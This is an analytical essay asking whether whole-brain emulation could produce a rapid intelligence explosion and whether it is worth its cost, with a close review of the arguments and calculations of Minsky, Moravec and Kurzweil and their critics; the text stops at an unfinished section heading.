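# Could Whole-Brain Emulation Bring a Rapid Technological Singularity, and Is It Worth the Resources?

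## What brain emulation is and what rapid change it is supposed to bring

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. Researchers would record the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, then build a computer model whose internal workings reproduce the brain's behaviour. Emulating a person's brain is usually called mind uploading, and many who use that term hope the person's mind would carry on in the computer. The running copy is called an emulation, and nobody has yet made a faithful one, even of a worm. Writing for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, Muir (2026) reports in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that a human emulation might come within a lifetime.

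Most neuroscientists who want emulations want them as tools for studying how memory works or testing treatments. A smaller group of writers has claimed that minds on computers could work faster, multiply and redesign themselves, and that history would then move much faster.

An emulation has to do more than act like the original. Suppose a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from someone's diary to write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a simulation, because the output matches but the processes that produce it do not. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none.

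### The two halves of the task

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Each neuron sends the information it extracts from its inputs along a branching fibre, the axon, to other neurons, which can number in the thousands and are often far away (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). Signals cross from cell to cell at synapses. The brain has about 170 trillion of these, or about 2,000 per neuron. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through what synapses.

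A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, splits brain emulation into two largely separate problems. Scanning means reading out the structure of one particular brain, including the strength of its synapses. This currently destroys the brain, because microscopes that can resolve synapses throughout a brain need dead, chemically fixed tissue. Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons and synapses respond and change. Emulating a person requires both, because the scan records the wiring that holds their memories and skills, and the rules are needed to simulate how that wiring behaves.

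The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the limits of relying only on a map of neural connections. Biologists published such a map, called a connectome, for its 302 neurons in 1986. Four decades later, the best models reproduce the worm's basic movements but cannot learn. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons attributes this to missing data. Computers in the 1980s could already have simulated 302 neurons, but setting the parameters in each neuron's equations requires recordings from living cells. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in an immobilised worm for a few minutes.

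Still, modellers can get further with wiring than the worm example suggests. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model based on the connectome of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, and fed simulated sugar signals into its taste cells. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. The group kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it would not interfere, and the model did not fly, court or learn. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, fly connectomes also leave out electrical synapses, where signals pass directly between cells.

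Learning is the hard part of brain emulation because it depends on plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that underlie memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sorts the difficulty by timescale. The biophysics of how a neuron responds within milliseconds is well established. Changes that build up over minutes and hours are much less understood, and the growth and pruning of synapses over days and weeks even less. To learn the rules behind these slower changes, researchers would have to watch the same synapses for days, but imaging them at high enough resolution destroys the tissue. Most existing work therefore holds the synapses fixed. A human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. It also could not do research, and every account of emulations speeding up the world relies on them inventing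 things.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that there is little need to understand the brain before emulating it. Builders need a complete list of its parts and the local rules that determine how each part changes from one moment to the next. They don't need to know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is, or how intelligence arises from it.

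The approach depends on scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, finer activity stops mattering. Computers have such a level, since one can reproduce a chip's logic without tracking its electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation will fail. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, invited experts placed the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside small compartments of each cell. This is an educated guess, and only experiments on small brains will provide a firmer answer.

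### Faster, more numerous, better

Emulations could speed up change by running faster than living brains. The speed-up is how many times faster they run. At a speed-up of 10, an emulated scientist would do a year's thinking in about five weeks, with no change in its quality.

They could also be copied. Training a person takes decades, and the next person has to start over. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, pointed out that with machines only the first training takes a lot of time and effort, because the contents of one memory can go straight into another. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) also argued that adding more minds is an imperfect substitute for making one mind more capable. He preferred combining two experts in one head to putting them in the same room, because speech limits how much of their thinking people can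 share. Ten copies could do ten years of work in a year, but none of them would have followed a line of thought for longer than that year.

The remaining possibility is improvement, meaning minds that think better as well as faster. The main attraction of emulation is that its builders need not understand the mind they are copying, but this also means they would not know how to improve it. An emulation would be a convenient subject for experiments, since researchers could keep a back-up and try again. But this research would begin only after the first successful emulation, while speed and copying would follow much more directly, given enough hardware.

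### What "singularity" means

Writers use "singularity" to mean at least three things. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) describes three schools of thought, as classified by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, means accelerating change, in which technology improves along a steepening curve. The second follows the novelist Vernor Vinge and means a horizon beyond which forecasts are worthless. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded". The third means an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of minds builds a more intelligent one.

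These senses are in tension, because extending Kurzweil's curve past the horizon means forecasting where Vinge thought forecasting breaks down. From here on, "singularity" means the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level in which each generation of minds builds the next. Looser uses of the term are marked as such.

The argument for such an explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people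 need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often omit.

The first step holds by definition, but the definition does not determine the size of the later steps. Even a better designer may find the next improvement harder than the last, so the gains could shrink with each generation instead of building into an explosion. Chalmers has given the most careful version of the argument, with separate premises for each stage.

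Emulating a brain might not start Good's chain at all. Good mentioned in passing that simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He also reported B. V. Bowden's remark on British television in 1962 that a machine with the intelligence of a man is pointless because there is an easier way of making human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, then at double the cost they could probably build an ultraintelligent one. That may be right for a machine whose designers know what to enlarge, but doubling the spending on a copied brain buys a second copy or perhaps twice the speed. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities, and on that view neither purchase starts the chain.

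### The speed explosion

Computing speed could also undergo a runaway increase, an idea Chalmers traces to Solomonoff and illustrates with a short version Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, measured in the designers' own time, and the designers themselves run on the computers they improve. They begin at human speed, so the first doubling takes two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, and the third takes six months.

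| Doubling | Designers' speed-up while working on it | Calendar time it takes | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 10th | 512 | about 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours |
| 20th | 524,288 | about 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years. Infinitely many doublings fit inside four years, and in theory the speed at the end is infinite.

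The explosion depends on the doubling time staying at two years *of the designers' own time*. By the twentieth row, a new generation of chips has to be designed, manufactured and installed in two minutes. Thinking may speed up that much, but factories and laboratory tests do not. Suppose that six months of the original two years go on building and testing, which cannot be hurried. The steps then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, approaching six months. Progress is still very fast, but it never becomes infinite. Or suppose each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last. Every step then takes two calendar years, and the result is the same steady exponential growth that the computer industry has already had.

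Physical limits would eventually stop the series in any case. Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out unlimited speed, and that even in a classical universe, a finite supply of energy would do the same. He adds that human brains are probably far from the physical limits, so the series could go a long way before reaching them.

Solomonoff's own model depends on the number of researchers and doesn't require machines to think faster. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with today's community as 1, and let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys. A yearly budget *R* adds artificial researchers at the rate d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The cost of computing falls faster with more researchers, according to d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, where he set *A* so that a community of constant size would halve the cost every four years. Growth in each quantity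 speeds up growth in the other, and *c* reaches infinity after about 4.6 years if *R* is 1, 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling forever, since past falls had needed radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still thought the research community would probably grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

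A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. Chalmers gives an illustration that combines them, in which each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. At those rates, machines after twenty generations would be about a million times as fast and not quite seven times as intelligent. A world of ordinary minds running at enormous speed might change very quickly without reaching a singularity in the sense used here.

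### What the money could do instead

The opportunity cost of a project is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, people and time. Take a foundation with 100 million dollars, which Schons estimates could now pay for a map of a whole mouse brain in about five years. Suppose the foundation expects the map to hasten treatments that save 3,000 lives, and expects its next best project, a vaccine trial, to save 5,000. (Both numbers are invented.) The map's opportunity cost is then 5,000 lives, and choosing it would save 2,000 fewer lives than choosing the trial. If the trial would save only 1,000, the map would be the right choice. Justifying spending on emulation therefore requires showing that it would do more good than the best alternative, not just that it would be valuable.

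Qualified staff can be scarcer than money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included, so a large new programme would have to draw many of its staff away from other science. A dollar spent on handling and scanning brain tissue in bulk also makes more difference than one spent on faster computers. Sandberg and Bostrom observed that the mass market pays for faster computers anyway, while hardly anyone else pays for the tissue work.

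Anyone arguing for or against emulation therefore has to address both whether it would bring rapid change and whether it is the best use of the resources.

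## Minsky: replacing the brain and thinking a million times faster

Marvin Minsky co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory in 1959 and spent much of his career studying how to build a thinking machine. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an essay for *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) argued that people will eventually replace their brains with artificial ones, which could think a million times faster.

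Minsky began with ageing. Medicine has raised the average life span, but the maximum has stayed near 115 years, and he concluded that bodies wear out in ways that curing one disease after another won't fix. Surgeons already replace some worn-out organs, and he expected substitutes for all of them. But a person who received a different brain would lose the knowledge that makes them who they are, so a replacement brain has to be a copy of the original.

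Minsky thought longer life alone was not enough, because brains were too slow and too limited. He wrote that even prodigies learn no more than twice as fast as everyone else, and that any finite brain must eventually reach the limit of what it can learn. He expected researchers to work out what each of the brain's hundreds of specialised regions does, extend those regions, add new ones, and finally replace every part. The artificial brain would not have to run in "real time", because events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells.

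Minsky discusses copying a brain and improving it without distinguishing between the two, although in theory the millionfold speed-up requires only a copy.

### How much detail a copy needs

Minsky admitted that copying a brain is a large job. The builders would have to know how each synapse relates to the two cells it joins, and how it responds to the electric fields, hormones and other chemicals around it. But he thought they could ignore most of the finer detail. He argued that each system in a living thing has generally evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens in the smaller subsystems it depends on, since otherwise brains would not work. A copy therefore needs to reproduce only enough of each part's function to have the right effects on the other parts.

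This is a good reason to expect scale separation in brains where random disturbances are concerned. Molecules in a living cell constantly jostle, break and get replaced, and a mind that depended on the exact position of each would fail almost immediately. Leaving a mechanism out of a model is different, because the omission affects every cell at once. Alcohol changes how synapses work only modestly, but it does so throughout the brain, and a few glasses impair speech, judgement and memory. Minsky's principle makes it likely that most details can be left out, but it doesn't identify which ones.

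### Moravec's gradual replacement

The roboticist Hans Moravec had described a way to replace a brain piece by piece almost two decades earlier, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). In his imagined operation, the patient is awake and a computer stands beside the table. The surgeon, probably a machine, picks a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of the brain, measures its structure and chemistry without damaging it, and writes a program that simulates it. Fine wires give the program the same inputs as the neurons, so that surgeon and patient can compare the outputs.

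The surgeon then inserts tiny relays around the clump, and the patient gets a button that switches between the neurons and the simulation. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer. The patient can turn a control marked "speed" from slow to fast and think a thousand times faster. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) has the surgeon work down through the brain layer by layer, and the control goes from 1 to 10,000.

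Unlike a scan of a dead brain, Moravec's operation tests each piece while the original is still there for comparison, so it would show by experiment, clump by clump, how much detail is enough.

This test could miss faults, however, because a patient pressing the button notices only changes in whatever they are doing at the time. A simulated clump needed for recalling an old school friend's name could be faulty without anyone finding out for years. A comparison lasting seconds also can't show whether the simulated synapses will change correctly over days. The operation would also be long. At 100 neurons per clump, the brain's 86 billion neurons make 860 million clumps, and a surgeon who replaced one every second would need 27 years. The patient would not think any faster during the operation, because the simulations have to run at the same speed as the remaining living tissue.

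### Minsky's arithmetic

Minsky's essay contains several calculations, and they are nearly all correct.

| Minsky's claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A century of learning comes to about three billion bits | 2 bits a second × 12 hours a day × 100 years | 3.15 billion bits |
| Memorising Shakespeare takes at least four years | 130 million bits at the same rate | 4.1 years |
| A million machines, each placing a thousand parts a second, could build a trillion parts in minutes | 1 trillion ÷ 1 billion a second | about 17 minutes |
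| A machine that copies itself in a week could become a billion machines within a year | 30 doublings | 30 weeks |
| At a speed-up of a million, half a minute is like a year | 30 seconds × 1 million | 347 days |
| At the same speed-up, an hour is like a lifetime | 1 hour × 1 million | 114 years |

The rate of 2 bits a second comes from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. He reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and later took memory tests. People in these experiments never retained more than about 2 bits per second (the information in two yes-or-no answers) for any length of time. Minsky observed that the total over a lifetime would fit on a compact disc.

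Landauer's figure covers only what people can reproduce in a test, so copying a mind may be harder than it suggests. Minsky said there was no well-founded estimate for skills such as painting or skiing. Nobody knows which synapses hold which memories, so a scanner has to record every synapse. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) allows one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 800 trillion bits in total, about 250,000 times the contents of Minsky's compact disc.

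Minsky's construction figure also needs adjusting, because it assumes a trillion parts. Elsewhere in the essay he gives the brain about a hundred trillion synapses, and at one part per synapse the same machines would take about 28 hours. A day's delay hardly matters. The million machines are a harder requirement, because they have to place atoms exactly where their designers want them. Minsky took this idea from the nanotechnology of K. Eric Drexler, and in a foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* he had called the book's thinking "technically sound". More than thirty years after Minsky's essay, nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. Molecular engineering has advanced a great deal, but mostly through chemistry.

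### From fast chips to fast thought

Minsky gets his factor of a million by comparing one event in a chip with one event in a brain cell. The comparison is reasonable. Moravec puts a neuron's maximum at about 1,000 pulses a second, so a chip whose clock ticks a billion times a second is a million times faster. But between pulses a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, and a chip needs a great many ticks to calculate the result. On an ordinary computer, each processor also has to do this for many neurons in turn.

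A brain simulation can run slower than a living brain even on chips far faster than neurons. In 2025, the Japanese university UEC announced that researchers had used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, according to SciTechDaily, or about one for every 60 neurons. GeekWire reports that one second of mouse brain activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate, which is up to 32 million times slower than Minsky's proposal would require. The model was unusually detailed, with hundreds of compartments per neuron, so a simpler one would run faster. The speed of a human emulation would depend largely on how much of that detail it needs.

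Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power gives another way to estimate how much computing power the speed-up would need. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its workings are fairly well understood. It sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions a second. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

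The answer depends heavily on the last step. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give only one trillion. In 1991 he used the same figure for the retina and got ten trillion. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. Minsky distrusted that kind of assumption. In a 2011 recording for Web of Stories, he said it made him nervous when neuroscientists treated the brain's areas as practically the same, because "it's the differences that matter".

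Moravec's figure is also too low for an emulation that simulates neurons one by one. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he conceded is probably not enough to simulate a real neuron. He was assuming very efficient programs that imitate groups of a thousand neurons at a time. To write them, programmers would have to know what each group does. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec says that simulating every neuron from a wiring diagram would avoid this problem but take much more computing. Even using his lower figure, running one mind a million times faster than a biological brain would take 100 million trillion instructions a second.

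Minsky could fairly reply that he imagined computers as small as synapses, not a simulation running on a supercomputer. If every synapse had its own computer, no processor would have to serve many neurons in turn, and the speed of the parts would count for much more. Signals would still take time to travel, a problem the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had already pointed to in *Brain limits* (1989). He wrote that as switches get faster, simply getting a signal from one to another becomes a major issue. Suppose a signal takes ten milliseconds to cross a living brain. At a speed-up of a million, it would have to cross the artificial one in ten nanoseconds. Light travels only three metres in that time, so a machine the size of a head could meet this limit but one the size of a sports hall could not. Minsky's number is therefore not physically absurd, but it depends on packing trillions of synapse-sized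 computers into a small space, which would require the same nanotechnology as his construction machines.

### Speed and getting unstuck

Later in the essay, Minsky argues that people think well because they can try something else when one approach fails, and that speed has little to do with it. Computer programs of the time, he wrote, halted or produced nonsense when something went wrong. People can switch approaches because the brain represents the same knowledge in several forms, whereas someone who understood a thing in only one way would get stuck when that way failed. The brain also runs several lines of thought in parallel, and higher-level systems track how each is doing and restate the problem when necessary.

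If two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares, because every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour. Someone who knows only how to try arrangements will keep failing, and thinking faster will only make them fail more often. Thinking about the colours settles the question in a few seconds at ordinary human speed.

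There is no outright contradiction here. A faithful copy of a person would inherit that person's ways of getting unstuck and could try them all a million times faster, but it would also run out of them that much sooner. Minsky guessed that a brain might be able to keep learning for several centuries. At his speed-up, three centuries would take less than three hours. He also suspected that people had gained little wisdom in two thousand years, although they had learned a great deal. The copy could do two thousand years of thinking in about 17.5 hours, but if Minsky was right about the plateau, it is hard to see why that would make it much wiser.

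Minsky's solution was to increase the brain's capacity as well as its speed. Moravec saw the same need. Moravec's imagined patient, running 10,000 times faster, finds that friends' sentences last for hours, and has to reprogram when boredom sets in and then add memory to make use of the extra time. Moravec also imagined people merging their memories and skills, which would add new ways of thinking, but only once somebody adequately understood how the programs that make up a person are organised. All these improvements require an understanding of the mind that simply copying a brain was meant to make unnecessary.

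Minsky was not much impressed by raw speed. In a 2010 interview for NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he dismissed the fast searching of chess programs as a stupid trick. He wanted 20 or 30 methods for different kinds of problems, and something above them to choose which to use.

### What Minsky later said about simulating brains

By 2013 the European Union was backing the Human Brain Project, a very large attempt to simulate a human brain. According to Calum Chace's *Human Brain Project*, Minsky said in an interview that year that the project had a 98 per cent chance of failure, because it set out to map connections instead of developing a theory of how brains make minds. *Marvin Minsky on AI*, the interviewer's own page (Danaylov, 2013), lists the project among the subjects they discussed.

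Minsky reasoned the same way in a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, quoted in *Kurzweil Interviews Minsky* (Danaylov, 2014). He said that nobody can understand a computer by knowing how its transistors work, and that people who study the brain from the bottom up "don't know what to look for". This is a stronger objection to explaining a brain than to copying one, since an exact copy of a computer will run its software whether or not the copyist understands it. But no brain copy will be exact. Minsky had argued in 1994 that a copy can leave out most details, and his later remarks imply that choosing which ones requires a theory of thinking.

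He had also lost interest in merely copying people. "There's no point in making just another person," he told Susan Kruglinski of Discover in 2007. He thought the aim should be a machine that can do things people can't. He also said that neural networks were making little progress because they were fairly simple. Large neural networks now run the most capable AI systems, so his 98 per cent deserves less weight than the argument behind it.

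According to Chace, Minsky also feared that if a project as large as the Human Brain Project failed, it would bring on another "AI winter", a period in which disappointed backers withdraw their money from the whole field for years.

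## Kurzweil: uploading on a timetable set by computing trends

Minsky expected people to replace their brains eventually, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted when. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) predicts that a machine will match human intelligence by 2029, that people will be able to upload their minds by the end of the 2030s, and that the singularity will come in 2045. Kurzweil bases these dates mainly on the trend in how much computing a dollar buys.

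Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean an enormous expansion of human intelligence as people merge with their machines. This is a looser sense than a chain of minds in which each builds a better one.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law covers any process that builds on its own results. Each generation of tools helps make the next, so advances come closer and closer together. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

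Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually stops improving, but he says a new one has always taken over in computing, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, a short version of the argument, reports that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, to take over next. They haven't, and silicon chips still do nearly all the world's computing.

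The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts the law into equations. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Then d*W*/d*t* = *aW*, where *a* is a constant, so knowledge grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time. He then adds that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially. The growth rate *a* then rises exponentially instead of staying constant, so *W* grows double-exponentially and its doubling time keeps shrinking.

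Solomonoff's equations reach infinity within a few years, but Kurzweil's double exponential stays finite at every date. Kurzweil points out that a slightly stronger assumption, that knowledge grows in proportion to the square of existing knowledge, would also produce infinity. He rejects it because matter and energy are finite and because the historical data fit the double exponential. He therefore has to decide how steep his curve must be to count as a singularity.

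The weakest assumption is that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. As with the speed explosion, faster computers do little to accelerate factories and laboratory tests.

### Two estimates for a brain

Kurzweil distinguishes a machine that can do what human brains do from a copy of a particular person. He thinks the first requires only a functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does without modelling every neuron. He compares this to an artificial pancreas, which controls blood sugar without simulating individual pancreatic cells.

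Kurzweil estimates the computing power required in three ways. Moravec's figure for the retina, scaled up to the whole brain by weight, gives about 10^14 calculations a second. The engineer Lloyd Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would also need about 10^14. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, used 10^8. That is 10,000 calculations a second per neuron, or 10^15 for 100 billion neurons. Kurzweil rounds up to 10^16 to be safe.

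Uploading needs more, because a particular person's memories and skills depend on the details of their synapses:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 100 signals a second × 1,000 calculations per signal = 10^19 calculations a second

The memory requirement rises even more, from 10^13 bits to 10^18. The higher figure is based on 10,000 bits per connection, whereas Moravec allowed eight.

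Kurzweil treats the agreement between his three lower estimates as evidence that they are about right. But all three are extrapolated from a small region with a fairly well-understood job, on the assumption that the rest of the brain is similar. That assumption made Minsky nervous. The pancreas comparison also works only for the functional simulation. Any device that controls blood sugar will do as a pancreas, but an upload needs the person's own memories as well as a working memory system. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and the 2025 report on brain emulation give a far wider range of estimates for uploading, depending on how much detail a copy needs.

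### From an estimate to a date

In 2005, by Kurzweil's figures, a thousand dollars bought a little more than 10^9 calculations a second. Reaching 10^16 takes a ten-millionfold improvement, or about 23 doublings. One doubling a year would get there in 2028, but his chart gives 2025 because he expects the doubling time to shrink. He then moves the date to around 2020 by counting specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the Internet, though the appendix gives 2023.

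Uploading requires a thousand times as much computing as functional simulation, or about ten more doublings (2^10 = 1,024). At one doubling a year, that would take ten years, but Kurzweil estimates about eight because the doubling time is shrinking. He therefore claims that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy enough computing for an upload.

By the same arithmetic, if Kurzweil has underestimated the computing needed by a factor of a thousand, the date would be only eight years later. The last two columns of the table below show the delay if the doubling time stops shrinking.

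| Underestimate | Kurzweil's delay | Delay with one-year doublings | Delay with two-year doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | about 8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million times | about 15 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion times | about 21 years | 30 years | 60 years |

This is a good answer to the objection that brains need more computing power than Kurzweil thinks. It doesn't help if a model has the wrong rules for its synapses, because a faster computer would still produce the wrong behaviour.

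Kurzweil puts the capacity of the whole human race at 10^26 calculations per second, assuming ten billion people at 10^16 each. He expects a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing at that price, it will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year. He chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he judged this change profound enough. The curve in the appendix doesn't reach the same price until 2049. Neither calculation includes uploads or machines designing better machines.

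### What uploading contributes

Kurzweil thinks copying a brain without understanding it is unlikely to work, because only a theory of how the brain operates can show which details matter. He grants that it is possible in principle, as Sandberg and Bostrom would later argue. He expects scientists to confirm such a theory in 2029 by building a functional simulation that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Meanwhile, nanobots, robots no bigger than blood cells, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record a living person's synapses. He expects the theory, the scan and the hardware to be available in the early 2030s, and allows the rest of the decade for getting uploading to work.

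Kurzweil would check an uploaded copy of Jane Smith with a personal Turing test, which the copy passes if a judge who talks to it cannot tell it from the original. A language model that merely imitated her might also pass, at least with a judge who didn't know her well.

Kurzweil is the best-known prophet of both uploading and the singularity, but he doesn't argue that uploading will cause the singularity. He expects nanobots to add artificial intelligence to living brains bit by bit, until in the 2030s the artificial part does most of the thinking. People would then have uploaded themselves without noticing the transfer. His 2045 date for the singularity could therefore hold even if nobody ever scanned a brain, dead or living, and made a working copy of it on a computer.

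### How the dates have held up

Some of the 2005 predictions have now come due.

| Prediction | Kurzweil's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10^16 calculations a second | early 2010s | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| A thousand dollars buys 10^16 | 2020, 2023 or 2025 | Missed |
| Nanobots can scan a living brain from inside | late 2020s | Nobody has built one; scanning every synapse still destroys the brain |
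| A machine passes the Turing test | by 2029 | Chatbots have passed short versions |
| First successful upload | end of the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

How far Kurzweil's price forecast missed depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at 1,999 dollars, does about 105 trillion 32-bit operations a second, the usual kind in scientific simulation. That is about 5 × 10^13 per thousand dollars, nearly 200 times too little. If we count the crude 4-bit operations that AI programs can use, the card falls short by a factor of about six. Measured in 32-bit operations, computing per dollar has doubled about every 15 months since 2005, which is remarkable progress but less than Kurzweil's forecast required.

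The shortfall hardly matters for uploading, because the bigger obstacles are the scan and the rules for running it, which nobody can buy. At the card's launch price, 10^19 calculations a second would cost about 190 million dollars, which a government or large company could afford. The full machine would cost more, since the cards' own memory would hold only about a fortieth of the data.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both 2029 and 2045. He now expects nanobots to be able to copy the contents of a living brain in the early 2040s, a few years later than he previously predicted. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his forecasts, gives the same two main dates and quotes his prediction that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". In a 2024 Guardian interview, however, he spoke of a millionfold increase. If the two figures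 measure the same thing, he has kept the date but cut the predicted increase by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to about eight years of growth by his own arithmetic.

The 2029 prediction has held up best. Many AI researchers thought it absurd in 2005, but it no longer looks that way. However, the machines that made it plausible learned mostly from text and were not built by simulating brain regions. If one passes a Turing test, that won't confirm any theory of how brains work, and Kurzweil needed such a theory to decide what an upload must include. AI could still help by doing the neuroscience, but that would be a different argument from the one in his book, and the timetable would depend on how fast laboratories can run experiments.

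### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's timetable. Allen had funded a large brain research institute, so he had some idea of how fast the field was moving. He and Greaves accepted that computers would keep getting faster but questioned where the software would come from. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They did not expect any of these by 2045.

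They thought a "complexity brake" would slow our understanding of the brain. The closer researchers look, the more variation they find among neurons, so understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). A computer has billions of identical transistors. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, so scientists have to work out each one separately. They didn't think duplicating the brain would avoid the problem either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights their point that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't tell anyone how it flies.

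Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book and had cited only the 2001 essay. His main answer to the complexity brake is that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves claim, because its design has to fit in the genome. The book puts the human genome at about 800 million bytes, or 30 to 100 million once compression removes the repetition. A design that small can't specify trillions of connections one by one, so it must reuse the same circuits, as the cerebellum does when it repeats a wiring pattern billions of times. He also says that critics who expect the work to take a century are assuming a steady pace, even though the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year.

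The genome argument is a good reply about brains in general, but it weakens Kurzweil's case for uploading. In a note to the book, he calculates that a mature brain contains about a billion times as much information as the genome's design for it, because the brain keeps organising itself as it interacts with the world. That extra information makes one person different from another. Even researchers who knew the whole design would have to measure all the extra information to make an upload.

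When Kurzweil argues from better scanners, he assumes that understanding keeps up with data. That hasn't happened with *C. elegans*. Researchers have its wiring diagram but haven't yet used it to build a model that can learn. Allen and Greaves look right about the brain so far, but much less right about AI, which has advanced rapidly by the route they listed last, building something from scratch.

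### Miller's "wild guess"

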